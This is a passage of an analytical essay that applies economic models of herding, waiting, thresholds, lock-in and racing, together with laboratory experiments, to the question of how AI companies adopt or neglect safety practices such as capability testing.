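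Large groups do better than the formula predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), groups of three to about a hundred people played the game once for a benefit of €10 each. The formula predicts that large groups will fail nearly half the time or more, but every group of at least 15 had a volunteer, because roughly one person in five volunteered whatever the group's size. This is somewhat encouraging for actions that take little effort, such as a warning, but the stakes were tiny and the players were not competitors.

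| | Waiting for outside news | Waiting for a rival's result | Waiting for a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the wait | News that arrives anyway, or a benefit far above the cost | A first adopter, or a deadline | One company that acts |
| What the others do next | Carry on as before | Adopt quickly if the practice works, drop it if it doesn't | Nothing, since the job is done |
| Effect of more companies | None | Each is less likely to go first | Each is less likely to act |
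| Who moves first | The company with the most to gain | The best-informed company in favor | The company with the lowest cost |

A dangerous-capability evaluation can belong in either of the last two columns. Once one company has written a good list of test questions, the others can use it. But a trial on Anthropic's model reveals little about how dangerous OpenAI's model is, so OpenAI has to run its own. Anthropic's trial only helps OpenAI decide whether that is worth doing.

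### What a first mover gives away

A first adopter can publish its test methods and what they cost, which lets others adopt faster and with fewer mistakes but also makes waiting more attractive. If these publications cut a follower's cost from 1 to 0.6, the value of waiting for a leader rises from 0.9 to 1.08. Each of the two companies is then less likely to go first, and the chance that neither does rises from 79 to 85 percent.

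Secrecy gives companies less reason to wait. If results became public only one time in four, each company would go first with probability 4/9, and the chance that neither moved would be only 31 percent. If results never became public, waiting would be pointless and both companies would adopt at once, but half the time they would both have paid for a useless practice. Companies publish little about weight security, so they have little reason to wait for each other's results there. If they are slow to protect their models, cost or a lack of pressure from customers is a more likely explanation.

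Publishing evidence before anyone decides can also have mixed effects. Hendricks and Kovenock expect that a law requiring oil companies to file their seismic reports would probably help on average. But a company that would have drilled based on its own survey may give up after seeing a neighbor's bad one, even though its well would have informed both companies. Similarly, an AI company that saw its rivals' disappointing pilot studies might cancel a trial from which the whole industry would have learned.

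### Remedies and their weak points

All companies could agree to start on the same day, which would end the delay. The 2026 calls for a pause on condition that rivals pause too rely on the same idea. In the example, though, each company gets 0.5 from starting together, no more than it could expect without an agreement, because none of them learns from another's trial. Only the public gains, since companies test their models sooner. The agreement is also unstable, because a company that trusts the others to keep it can get 0.9 by quietly waiting, and outsiders can hardly tell a serious trial from a token one.

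It would be cheaper for one company to run the trials while the others help pay. If OpenAI paid Anthropic 0.2 for going first, both would end up with 0.7. With six companies, each could end up with 0.83. An industry association like the Frontier Model Forum could collect the money, but every company would prefer to stay out and read the results while the others contribute. Private evidence also makes these deals harder to reach. In Hendricks and Kovenock's bargaining model, one oil company has the right to drill second and can offer to buy the other's lease. If its survey is good, it wants the other company to be pessimistic and sell cheaply. If its survey is poor, it wants the other to be optimistic and drill. It therefore never fully reveals what it knows. Hendricks and Kovenock also suspect that companies rarely make such deals while each still hopes to go second.

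AI companies could also take turns going first, because each new generation of models brings new tests to try. In an experiment reported in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, pairs of players with equal costs mostly took turns volunteering. When their costs differed, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer. If AI companies behaved the same way, most of the work would probably fall to the developers with the most biologists and chips, who may also have the most to lose from a delay.

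A deadline, such as the end of the second period in the example, limits how long companies can wait. Without one, two companies that had both waited would face the same choice again, and on average almost four periods would pass before one of them acted. But companies with the same deadline tend to act at the last moment. Kopányi-Peuker cites an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all. About 84 percent of the groups managed it, two thirds of them in the last moments. If everyone adopts just before the deadline, nobody learns from anyone else. Hendricks and Kovenock suggest unequal deadlines instead. If OpenAI had to decide in the first period, it would adopt and get 0.5, and Anthropic would follow with 0.9, the best possible total. But a regulator would have to choose which company goes first, and that company would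 have good reason to object.

Rewards for going first can be too small or too large. A reward of 0.2 for adopting in the first period raises each company's probability of doing so from 1/9 to 5/9. Exactly one company then goes first about half the time, and the two companies' combined gain is the largest such a reward can produce. With a reward of 0.4, both adopt at once and learn nothing from each other, so apart from the reward they are no better off than with none. *Rational exuberance* (Heidhues and Melissas, 2012) finds more generally that when public news about an investment is very good, governments should tax early investors, because so many invest that their choices reveal little. When the news is bad enough, a tax does harm and a subsidy may help. The paper also cites a model in which companies postpone investing because they hope for a larger subsidy later.

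The reward for going first need not be money. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) asked people to give up part of a $10 bonus to help someone who had received none, when one volunteer was enough. When helping cost $1, 22 percent of anonymous participants volunteered at the first possible instant, compared with 36 percent of those whose group would learn who had paid. When it cost $4, recognition made little difference, and the shares were 15 percent and 19 percent. Public praise may be enough to get a company to publish the first safety framework, which costs little to write, but probably not to get it to run the first long and expensive trial.

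## Threshold models: when early adopters bring in the others

In the herding and waiting models, Anthropic's decision to run novice trials affects OpenAI only by giving it information. But the decision can also change how much OpenAI would gain from running trials, even if both companies already know exactly how well trials work. OpenAI then has an adoption threshold, the number of other companies that must run trials before it runs them too.

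### Small differences between industries

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) analyzed decisions that depend on how many others have already made the same choice, using riots as his main example. The more people have joined a riot, the less likely the police are to arrest any one of them, so even cautious people may join once many others have.

Suppose Anthropic would run novice trials even if nobody else did. OpenAI needs to see one other company run them first, Google DeepMind two, Meta three, Amazon four and Microsoft five (the numbers are invented). Anthropic starts and OpenAI follows. The two of them bring in Google DeepMind, and eventually all six run trials. Now suppose OpenAI needs to see two others instead of one. Anthropic still starts, but no company is willing to be second, so the other five never run a trial.

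In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, one at each level, and all of them riot. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, one person would break a window alone. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Likewise, five AI companies that don't run novice trials may oppose them, or they may all be waiting for a second adopter.

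Average willingness is also a poor predictor of how many companies adopt a practice. If six companies would each run trials as soon as one other did, none would start, even though they are on average much more willing than the six that all ended up running trials.

In Granovetter's simplest model, nobody leaves after joining, but AI companies can drop a practice, and the effect of one exit depends on who leaves. Suppose all six companies are running trials and their thresholds are unchanged. If Microsoft, the most reluctant, stops, the others continue, because Amazon still sees four other companies running trials. If OpenAI stops for good instead, Microsoft sees only four others and stops too. Amazon then sees three and stops, and the remaining companies follow in turn until only Anthropic is running trials.

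### How a rival's precautions raise the value of one's own

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, show how they can arise, with the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in itself but usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected. Screening is worth less to an airline if the others don't screen, because a bag from one of them may destroy its plane anyway.

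Dangerous-capability evaluations could work the same way. If a rival's untested model helps someone carry out an attack, governments might shut down the whole industry, including companies that had tested carefully. Let p be the chance that a company's own untested model causes such a disaster, q the chance that a rival's untested model does, L the loss to each company, and c the cost of testing. Testing removes the company's own risk entirely. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second disaster does no further damage.

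If OpenAI tests, Anthropic can either pay c to test or accept an average loss of pL, so it tests if c < pL. If OpenAI doesn't test, Anthropic loses qL on average from OpenAI's model even if it tests, and pL + (1 − p)qL if it doesn't. Testing therefore reduces Anthropic's average loss by pL(1 − q), so it tests only if c is less than that. The factor 1 − q is the chance that OpenAI's model doesn't ruin both companies.

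With p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and L = 10, the two limits are 2 and 1.4. If testing costs 1.6, Anthropic's expected costs are:

| | OpenAI tests | OpenAI doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic doesn't test | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each test if the other does and skip the tests if the other skips them, so "both test" and "neither tests" are both stable, although each company would rather pay 1.6 than 4.4.

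This only happens if testing costs between 1.4 and 2. Below 1.4, both companies test whatever the other does. Between 2 and 4.4, neither tests, although both would be better off if both did. In this range, which is a prisoner's dilemma, an early adopter doesn't bring in the other company, because the other saves money by skipping the tests whatever the first does. L leaves out the harm to the victims of an attack, so testing may be worthwhile for the public at much higher costs.

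With more companies, the range of c in which one company's choice depends on the others' is determined by how disasters spread. A bomb on a plane explodes only once, so with six airlines the lower limit is still about 1.5. Kunreuther and Heal contrast this with a computer virus, which can infect every machine on a network from one unprotected computer. A disaster that turned governments against AI in general would be more like the virus. In that case, a company tests if c is below pL(1 − q)<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of rivals that don't test. With six companies, the limit is 2 if all the rivals test and 0.34 if none do.

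This formula produces Granovetter's thresholds. Six companies whose testing costs are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so all six test. If the second company's cost is 0.5 instead of 0.4, its threshold rises to 2 and only the first company tests. Each of the other five then has an expected cost of 8.1, whereas none would have paid more than 1.6 if all six had tested.

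Kunreuther and Heal treat p and q as fixed but acknowledge that terrorists may respond to security measures. Likewise, thieves who find Anthropic's model weights well protected may try to steal OpenAI's instead, so each company that improves its security gives the others more reason to do the same.

Other people's precautions can also make one's own less useful. If a disease spreads only from person to person and everyone else has been vaccinated, there is no point in getting the vaccine. Likewise, once one company has written a good list of test questions that all can use, the others need not write their own. Such practices have no tipping point. Companies instead face the volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather let another do the work.

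In the two-company example, a government could get both companies to test with a fine of just over 0.2 for not testing, or with a subsidy of the same size for testing. If each company had to pay for the damage its model did to the other, testing would be worthwhile at any cost up to 5. But a court would have to establish whose model had caused the harm, which could be slow, as it was for the investigators who took many months to trace the Lockerbie bag.

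Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. In AI, a cloud provider could similarly sell computing power only to developers that test their models.

### The smallest group that can tip the rest

A regulator or campaigner may need to persuade only a few companies to adopt a safety practice for the rest to follow. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) defines a tipping set as a group whose adoption makes adopting the best choice for everyone else. The more each new adopter increases the practice's benefit to the others, the smaller this group can be.

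Which companies adopt first can matter more than how many do. Suppose three frontier developers and three smaller companies could each test at a cost of 0.9, with p and L as before. An untested model from a frontier developer ruins the others with probability 0.6, and one from a smaller company with probability 0.1. If Anthropic and OpenAI start testing, testing becomes worth 1.46 to Google DeepMind, so it follows. Testing is then worth 1.62 to each smaller company, so they follow too. If Anthropic and all three smaller companies start instead, testing is worth only 0.8 to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and neither joins.

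Heal and Kunreuther prove a general version of this result. If each adopter has the same effect on all the others, the smallest tipping set consists of the adopters with the largest effects. A campaigner should therefore work on the companies whose accidents would hurt the others most, which may not be the keenest to adopt. In the cascade model, she should instead work on the company whose judgment the others trust most. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, only the player who gains most from the status quo can tip the other nine into adopting, and if that player later withdraws, all the others do too.

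The first mover loses money until the others follow. In the two-company example, Anthropic's expected cost rises from 4.4 to 4.6 if it tests alone and falls to 1.6 once OpenAI also tests. Anthropic would willingly test first if it expected OpenAI to notice and respond. But if Anthropic improves its weight security instead, OpenAI may never find out.

### Lock-in

Under lock-in, no company gains by changing alone, though all might prefer another state. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where many people buy their first cars at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. Everybody soon drives on the same side, but a trivial event, such as a dog running into the road, may determine which side.

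In Arthur's model, people arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Half start out preferring one and half the other. Suppose AI companies are choosing between a strict and a loose template for a safety framework. Half of them gain 2 units more from the strict template, and half gain 2 units more from the loose one. Each company that adopts a template adds 1 unit to its value for later adopters, because auditors and customers get used to it.

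Once the loose template is three adopters ahead, every later company chooses it, even those that prefer the strict one. If twelve companies adopt in random order, one template gets that far ahead 76 percent of the time, and it is equally likely to be the loose or the strict one. If each earlier adopter adds 2 instead of 1 to a template's value, all later companies end up choosing the same template 98 percent of the time.

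A regulator who wants the strict template has to act early. When the loose template is three adopters ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 can win back a company that prefers the strict one, but when it is ten ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 8. Arthur (1989) likewise concludes in the published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse lock-in, and adds that lock-in can get worse if people anticipate what later adopters will choose.

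Lock-in should be weaker among AI companies than in Arthur's model, where adopters choose only once, because the companies can revise their frameworks and agree to switch together.

Heal and Kunreuther describe a theory by Avinash Dixit in which some people join a club even though its existence makes them worse off. They compare it to Granovetter's account of boys who steal cars, most without particularly wanting to, because they would lose status if they refused. A developer might similarly sign an industry code that it considers too weak because customers would wonder why its name was missing. Its signature would then increase the pressure on the next company to sign.

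### Races

In a race, unlike in the models so far, a company loses ground to a competitor that skips the tests, and it may gain more from speed when its rivals are cautious. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that shows how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Gan also tries to estimate how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule.

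The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their chips to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serve customers. The faster the companies go, the less time they have to learn how to keep their models safe. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, half of the industry's value goes to a single winner, and a company that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

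A company deciding whether to delay another month counts only a third of the safety gained, because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The delay costs it 0.25 percent because profits come later and 2.5 percent because its odds of winning fall. It therefore waits only if the delay reduces the danger to the industry by at least three times the sum of these losses, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, nobody's odds change and the companies count the whole danger, so they would wait for a reduction of as little as 0.25 percent.

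| | Chips spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each spends 25% of its chips on safety research | 75% | 54% |
| One company almost stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row shows roughly the most that safety audits could achieve in this model if they made every company spend five times as much on safety research. The companies would respond by racing faster, which would undo part of the safety gain. With the same safety spending and a common rule on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, could make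 AI safer but would not slow the race.

These numbers describe a scenario and aren't predictions. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing companies spend half their chips on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that companies are racing, only which rules would slow them if they are. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent. But Gan then attributes less than half of the difference to the contest, on average, and the rest to each company bearing only part of the danger it creates.

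The companies in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. If they could choose how much safety research to do, they would move chips from serving customers to safety, so Gan has to fix the amount. Real companies have customers to serve, which is probably a main reason they don't do more safety research. The model is therefore more useful for comparing rules on speed than for predicting how a company would respond to an audit.

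One company's restraint can make its rivals slow down or speed up. Gan finds that when one of N evenly matched companies slows down a little, the others also slow down if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each company keeps whether it wins or not. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The required ratio is 3 for three companies and 24 for six, so restraint is more likely to speed up rivals when there are more companies. A slowdown improves the rivals' odds of winning, which leaves them less to gain from speed when the prize is very large but makes competing more worthwhile when it is small. In the example the ratio is exactly 3, so a small slowdown has no effect on the rivals, but a large one slows them somewhat.

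In Gan's model, more competitors also make the race faster. Two companies use 11 percent of their chips for capability research, three use 50 percent, and four use the maximum of 95 percent. If all companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings. He also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that can pace themselves. In that model, a low risk of disaster allows the firms to race forever, a high risk rules that out, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace.

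### When early adopters succeed and when a weak norm lasts

To combine the tipping model with the race model, suppose that a company that tests its AI models while its rival doesn't loses customers worth d to the rival. If OpenAI tests, Anthropic now gains d by not testing, so it tests only if c + d is below pL. In the two-company example, where c is 1.6 and pL is 2, an early adopter can bring in the other company only if d is below 0.4. Above that, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither tests.

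A cheap, weak version of a practice can prevent the strict one from spreading. Suppose a short list of questions costs 0.3 and halves both p and q, while the full tests still cost 1.6 and remove the risk, and there is no race (d = 0). Without the short list, "both run the full tests" would be stable. With it, Anthropic can save 1.3 by switching to the list and adds only 1 to its expected loss, even if OpenAI runs the full tests. Both companies therefore use the list, at an expected cost of 2.65 each. That is less than the 4.4 each would face if neither tested, but more than the 1.6 each would face if both ran the full tests.

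If the short list removed only a quarter of the risk, the full tests would be stable again, because a company that switched to the list would add 1.5 to its expected loss. The list would also be stable, because a company that moved alone to the full tests would gain less than the extra cost. Early adopters could then tip the industry from the list to the full tests.

| What matters | Early adopters bring in the rest if | A weak norm or none lasts if |
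|---|---|---|
| Cost of the practice plus customers lost to rivals (c + d) | It is below the company's own expected loss (pL) | It is above pL |
| Spread of thresholds | Some company is ready to move at each step | One step is missing |
| Danger that each company poses to the others (q) | The most dangerous companies are among the first adopters | One of them stays out |
| Risk left by a cheaper version | It costs more than the cheaper version saves | It costs less |
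| Lead of the weak version | It is still small | Many companies have already adopted it |
| Visibility | Rivals can see who has adopted | They can't |

Published safety frameworks are highly visible, and a company loses little by publishing one because it delays no release. Promising to halt development risks a larger loss, because the loss d is greatest when a competitor is close behind. A company can avoid that loss by promising to halt only if all its rivals do, but then its threshold is the whole field, and if every company makes the same promise, none will halt first.

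## Laboratory experiments on following, waiting and racing

The models assume that companies weigh evidence correctly and then do what pays them best. Outsiders can't check this directly for AI companies because they don't know what a company's own pilot studies found. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the private signals and sets the payoffs, and can therefore tell whether a subject who joins the majority is ignoring her own evidence or has evidence that supports the same choice. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, also had subjects report their beliefs. However, the subjects in these experiments are mostly students who play alone for a few dollars, while a company's decision on novice trials involves biologists, lawyers and a chief executive.

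### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) turned the cascade model into a guessing game. The experimenters secretly picked one of two urns at random. In the simpler version, urn A held two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held two marked b and one marked a. Six students each drew one ball in private, announced in turn which urn they thought it was, and earned money for a correct guess. A student who drew b after two others had announced A was more likely to be right by announcing A as well.

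When the early guesses made a cascade possible, one formed about 70 percent of the time. Some cascades settle on the wrong urn because the first two students can both get misleading draws. In the model, this happens in 23 percent of cascades if students with evenly balanced evidence mostly follow their own draw, as 85 percent did in a later experiment.

The students followed each other less reliably than the model predicts. When a student's own draw contradicted a cascade already under way, she went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time, compared with only about 5 percent when her draw agreed with it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran a similar experiment and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than correct reasoning about probabilities.

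Anderson and Holt also used a harder pair of urns, with six a balls and one b in urn A, and five a balls and two b in urn B. An a ball is weak evidence for urn A, while a b ball is fairly strong evidence for urn B. After three a draws and one b draw, urn B is slightly more likely. Students made most of their mistakes in cases like this, because they tended to count draws instead of weighing them. Someone who counts the companies that have published a safety framework could make the same mistake. Frameworks are common and easy to publish, so twelve of them may be weaker evidence than one well-informed company's decision to drop an expensive test.

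### How strong the others' evidence must be

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined the data of 13 such experiments and estimated, for each situation, how often a subject would have earned more by going against her own draw. The average subject went against her draw only when the odds that it was misleading were better than 2 to 1, though she would have earned the most by doing so at anything above even odds. When following the others was the better choice, most subjects did not follow them.

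The bias is probably smaller than that. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, noted that Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the draws from the balls that subjects happened to draw, although the experimenters had told everyone what was in the urns. In small samples, such an estimate can be far from the true value. For four treatments, his method implied that even the first person to guess should go against her own draw, which can't be right. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors repeated the analysis with the true contents of the urns, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, mostly from the same experiments.

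| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the others are right at which the average subject follows them | 68% | 61% |
| Share of correct choices when following the others was better | 44% | 60% |

In the corrected analysis, subjects earned 87 percent of what they could have earned when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own draw. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite their own experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the tendency to favor one's own draw nearly disappeared. People may lose this tendency with experience, but AI companies decide on a new safety practice only a few times a year and learn slowly whether they were right.

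Even a small bias matters in the cascade model because followers are never very sure. In the example with five companies, Google DeepMind put the chance that novice trials are worthwhile at 57 percent, so it copied Anthropic and OpenAI against its own biologists' advice. The average subject needs 61 percent to go against their own information, and so would have followed the biologists' advice.

### How stubborn people help those who come later

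A company that sticks to its own evidence instead of copying others reveals that evidence to every company after it, so the herd starts later and draws on more evidence. The table shows how much this helps when each company's signal is right 70 percent of the time and everyone knows which rule the others use.

| Rule | Average number of decisions before copying starts | Chance that the eventual herd is right |
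|---|---|---|
| Copy when the others' evidence outweighs one's own; toss a coin when the two balance | 2.5 | 75% |
| Same, but follow one's own evidence when the two balance | 3.4 | 84% |
| Copy only when one choice is three companies ahead | 6.4 | 93% |

Under the last rule, a company that has unfavorable evidence and sees two more adopters than decliners skips the trials. It is right only 30 percent of the time, whereas copying the majority would have made it right 70 percent of the time. A company that cared only about its own results would therefore not choose this rule, although the industry would be better off if every company did.

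Real subjects are less consistent than any of these rules. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues tested what happens to their herds over longer sequences. Groups of 20 or 40 students at Caltech and UCLA guessed the urn in turn, earning $1 if they were right and 10 cents if they were wrong. Each draw pointed to the correct urn either five times in nine or six times in nine. The standard model predicts that almost every sequence should contain one cascade that lasts to the end, but this happened in only 25 of 322 sequences. In the rest, someone broke the cascade, often several times.

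Of the students who broke a cascade, 84 percent had a draw that contradicted it, so the others had good reason to take notice. The next student usually followed her own draw, and the group began to learn again. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21 percent of the time, whereas a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6 percent of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones.

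Cascades were more likely to last when students had stronger evidence. An unbroken cascade occurred in 5 of 172 sequences with the weaker draws and in 20 of 150 with the stronger ones. In one extra session, where draws were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had no break. Among the first ten students, a group closer in size to the AI industry, cascades survived in about 15 percent of sequences with the weaker draws and in 31 to 42 percent with the stronger ones.

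If AI companies behaved like these students, a mistaken consensus against a useful test would not last forever. Some company with good evidence for the test would run it anyway, and the others would reconsider. Unless the evidence is strong, a long run of companies making the same choice would more likely be caused by a law or customer pressure than by companies simply inferring from each other's choices. However, the students decided in seconds, and breaking a cascade cost them at most 90 cents. A company that breaks with its industry risks much more, and its head of safety has a reputation to protect.

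### Professional traders

Experience might change how people follow each other. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with 54 traders, brokers and clerks from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, where traders constantly watch what others do. Groups of five or six played the urn game for 15 rounds, with both the simple and the misleading urns. The professionals earned $4 for each correct guess, against $1 for the students, so that the game would be worth their time. In some sessions, subjects started with a sum of money and lost part of it for each wrong guess.

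The professionals were better than the students at judging how informative the others' guesses were. They also played the same way whether they stood to gain or to lose, whereas the students behaved as though losses mattered more to them than gains. But Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that financial professionals follow others' incorrect choices even when their own signals point the other way.

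Safety staff at AI companies are professionals too, and they may also be good at telling a rival's well-founded decision from a token one. But the traders knew what was in the urns and how each of the others had learned about them, whereas a biologist at Meta doesn't know how thorough a pilot study at Google DeepMind was. Traders also get results within minutes, which helps them develop judgment, while a company may never find out whether a test it skipped would have prevented an attack.

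### Do people wait as long as the models predict?

The urn games fix the order of moves, so they test waiting only indirectly. A company gains from waiting to see a rival's choice only if that choice could change its own. Someone who needs 61 percent certainty before she drops her own view will ignore some choices that should have changed her mind, so she has less reason to wait. The difference is small, because she would gain little from a choice that leaves her only 50 to 61 percent sure that she should switch. The bias should hardly matter when a company waits for a rival's results, since a published finding that trials caught a real danger needs little interpretation.

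More direct evidence comes from the volunteer's dilemma experiments that Kopányi-Peuker reports. About one person in five volunteered whatever the group's size, and groups with a deadline mostly acted at the last moment. Subjects therefore seem to delay less than the models predict when they decide once, but about as much as one would fear when they have a deadline. In both cases the volunteer gave up a small sum and knew exactly what the group would gain. An AI company considering the first novice trial doesn't know what it would give up or what the benefit would be, and uncertainty about the benefit is the reason to wait.

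### A committed quarter

Threshold models predict that a small group can sometimes change everyone's behavior. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired up the members, showed both the same picture of a face and asked them to name it. They earned money if they gave the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added people instructed to use a different name every time. The rest of the group switched to the new name when these people made up about a quarter of the group or more, but not when they made up less.

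Someone who knew what the whole group was doing would switch only after more than half had, because only then would the new name match more often. A quarter was enough because people judged by their last few partners. Some happened to meet the minority several times in a row and switched, which made the new name more common for everyone else. In the researchers' model, the required share rises when people remember more of their past encounters. AI companies know quite well what each of their competitors has published, so the share may be higher among them.

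The names also cost nothing to adopt, and no name was better than another. Novice trials take weeks, and whether a company gains by running them depends on their cost as well as on what other companies do. In the earlier example with six companies, a company whose tests cost more than 2, the average loss from its own untested model, would not have tested however many others did. The minority in the experiment also never gave in, because its members were following instructions. A company that pays for its own commitment may give up before the others follow.

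A quarter is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers must adopt expensive safeguards before others follow. It may be more useful for choices that are nearly free and benefit from uniformity, such as which definition of a danger level to use or how to lay out a test report. The mechanism also works in reverse, so if a few respected developers firmly refused to use a shared format, the rest might drop it.

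### The race game

In the urn and naming games, nobody loses when another player does well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in direct competition. The researchers recruited subjects online, paired them up, and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The payoffs for a round, in the game's currency, were:

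| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and in a tie both got 50. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A total of 340 people finished the experiment.

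Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They predicted that players would be safer with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

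The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people behaved differently from what their model predicted. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This comparison is weaker than a planned one, and the researchers recruited these subjects separately. Of the 97 subjects, 67 came from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the players' earlier moves and backgrounds.

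All the findings about how players reacted to each other came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned tests had failed. The clearest finding is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if the rival had played Unsafe in the previous round. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the effect was in the same direction but just missed statistical significance. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to play it later.

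The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had played Safe in the previous round, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this association is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among those who had just played Unsafe, it disappears or reverses. The researchers also warn that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next, because each move depends on everything before it.

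The rules of the game probably explain part of the result. Unsafe always earned a player 1.4 more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did, and only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without risking one. A real company that has fallen behind can still cause harm, because its untested model can help an attacker just as well as the leader's. Winning was also worth far more than anything else. If two players always chose Safe for nine rounds, each got 59. If one of them had switched to Unsafe just once, that player would have won the whole prize at a 10 percent risk of a setback, even in the riskiest version, and could expect about 99. So it is not surprising that changing the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made little difference.

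The setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their recklessness endangers their rival or the public, which is the central problem in the tipping and race models. The experiment also varied the level of risk but not the level of competition, so it can't show whether a smaller prize or a slower rival would have led players to act more safely.

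### Where the experiments fit the models

| Model | Prediction | Subjects' behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | People drop their own evidence as soon as the others' outweighs it | They do so only when it is clearly outweighed |
| Herding | Without outside news, a herd lasts | Most long herds break from within, and wrong ones correct themselves more often |
| Waiting | In a larger group, each person is less likely to act | About equally many act in groups of any size |
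| Thresholds | A minority can bring in the rest | It can when the new choice costs nothing extra |
| Racing | A player who risks more by cutting corners cuts fewer | No difference between a maximum risk of 60 and 90 percent |

Subjects in the experiments followed others less than the herding models predict and more than the racing models predict. When another person's choice was only information, they gave it too little weight. In the race game they matched a rival's Unsafe move, although Unsafe paid more per round whatever the rival had played. Rivalry may thus be a stronger reason for AI companies to follow each other than the belief that a competitor knows better. If so, news that a competitor has skipped its tests will spread bad practice more than news that it has run them will spread good practice. No single experiment has tested this with the same people and the same stakes, and the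 comparison between students guessing which urn was used and online workers racing for £2 is rough.

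## How safety and management practices spread in other industries

Chemical companies, hospitals, oil drillers and radio stations have also had to decide whether to follow others, with far more at stake than the students had in the experiments. But researchers often know little more about these decisions than who adopted a practice and when.

### Why similar timing does not prove copying

A researcher who finds that members of a group behave like the group's average cannot easily conclude that the average influences them, because the average consists of what the members do. Economists call this the reflection problem, since someone unfamiliar with mirrors who watches a person and their reflection move together can't tell which causes the other's movements. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski 1993) works out when a researcher can conclude that a group's average behavior influences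 its members.

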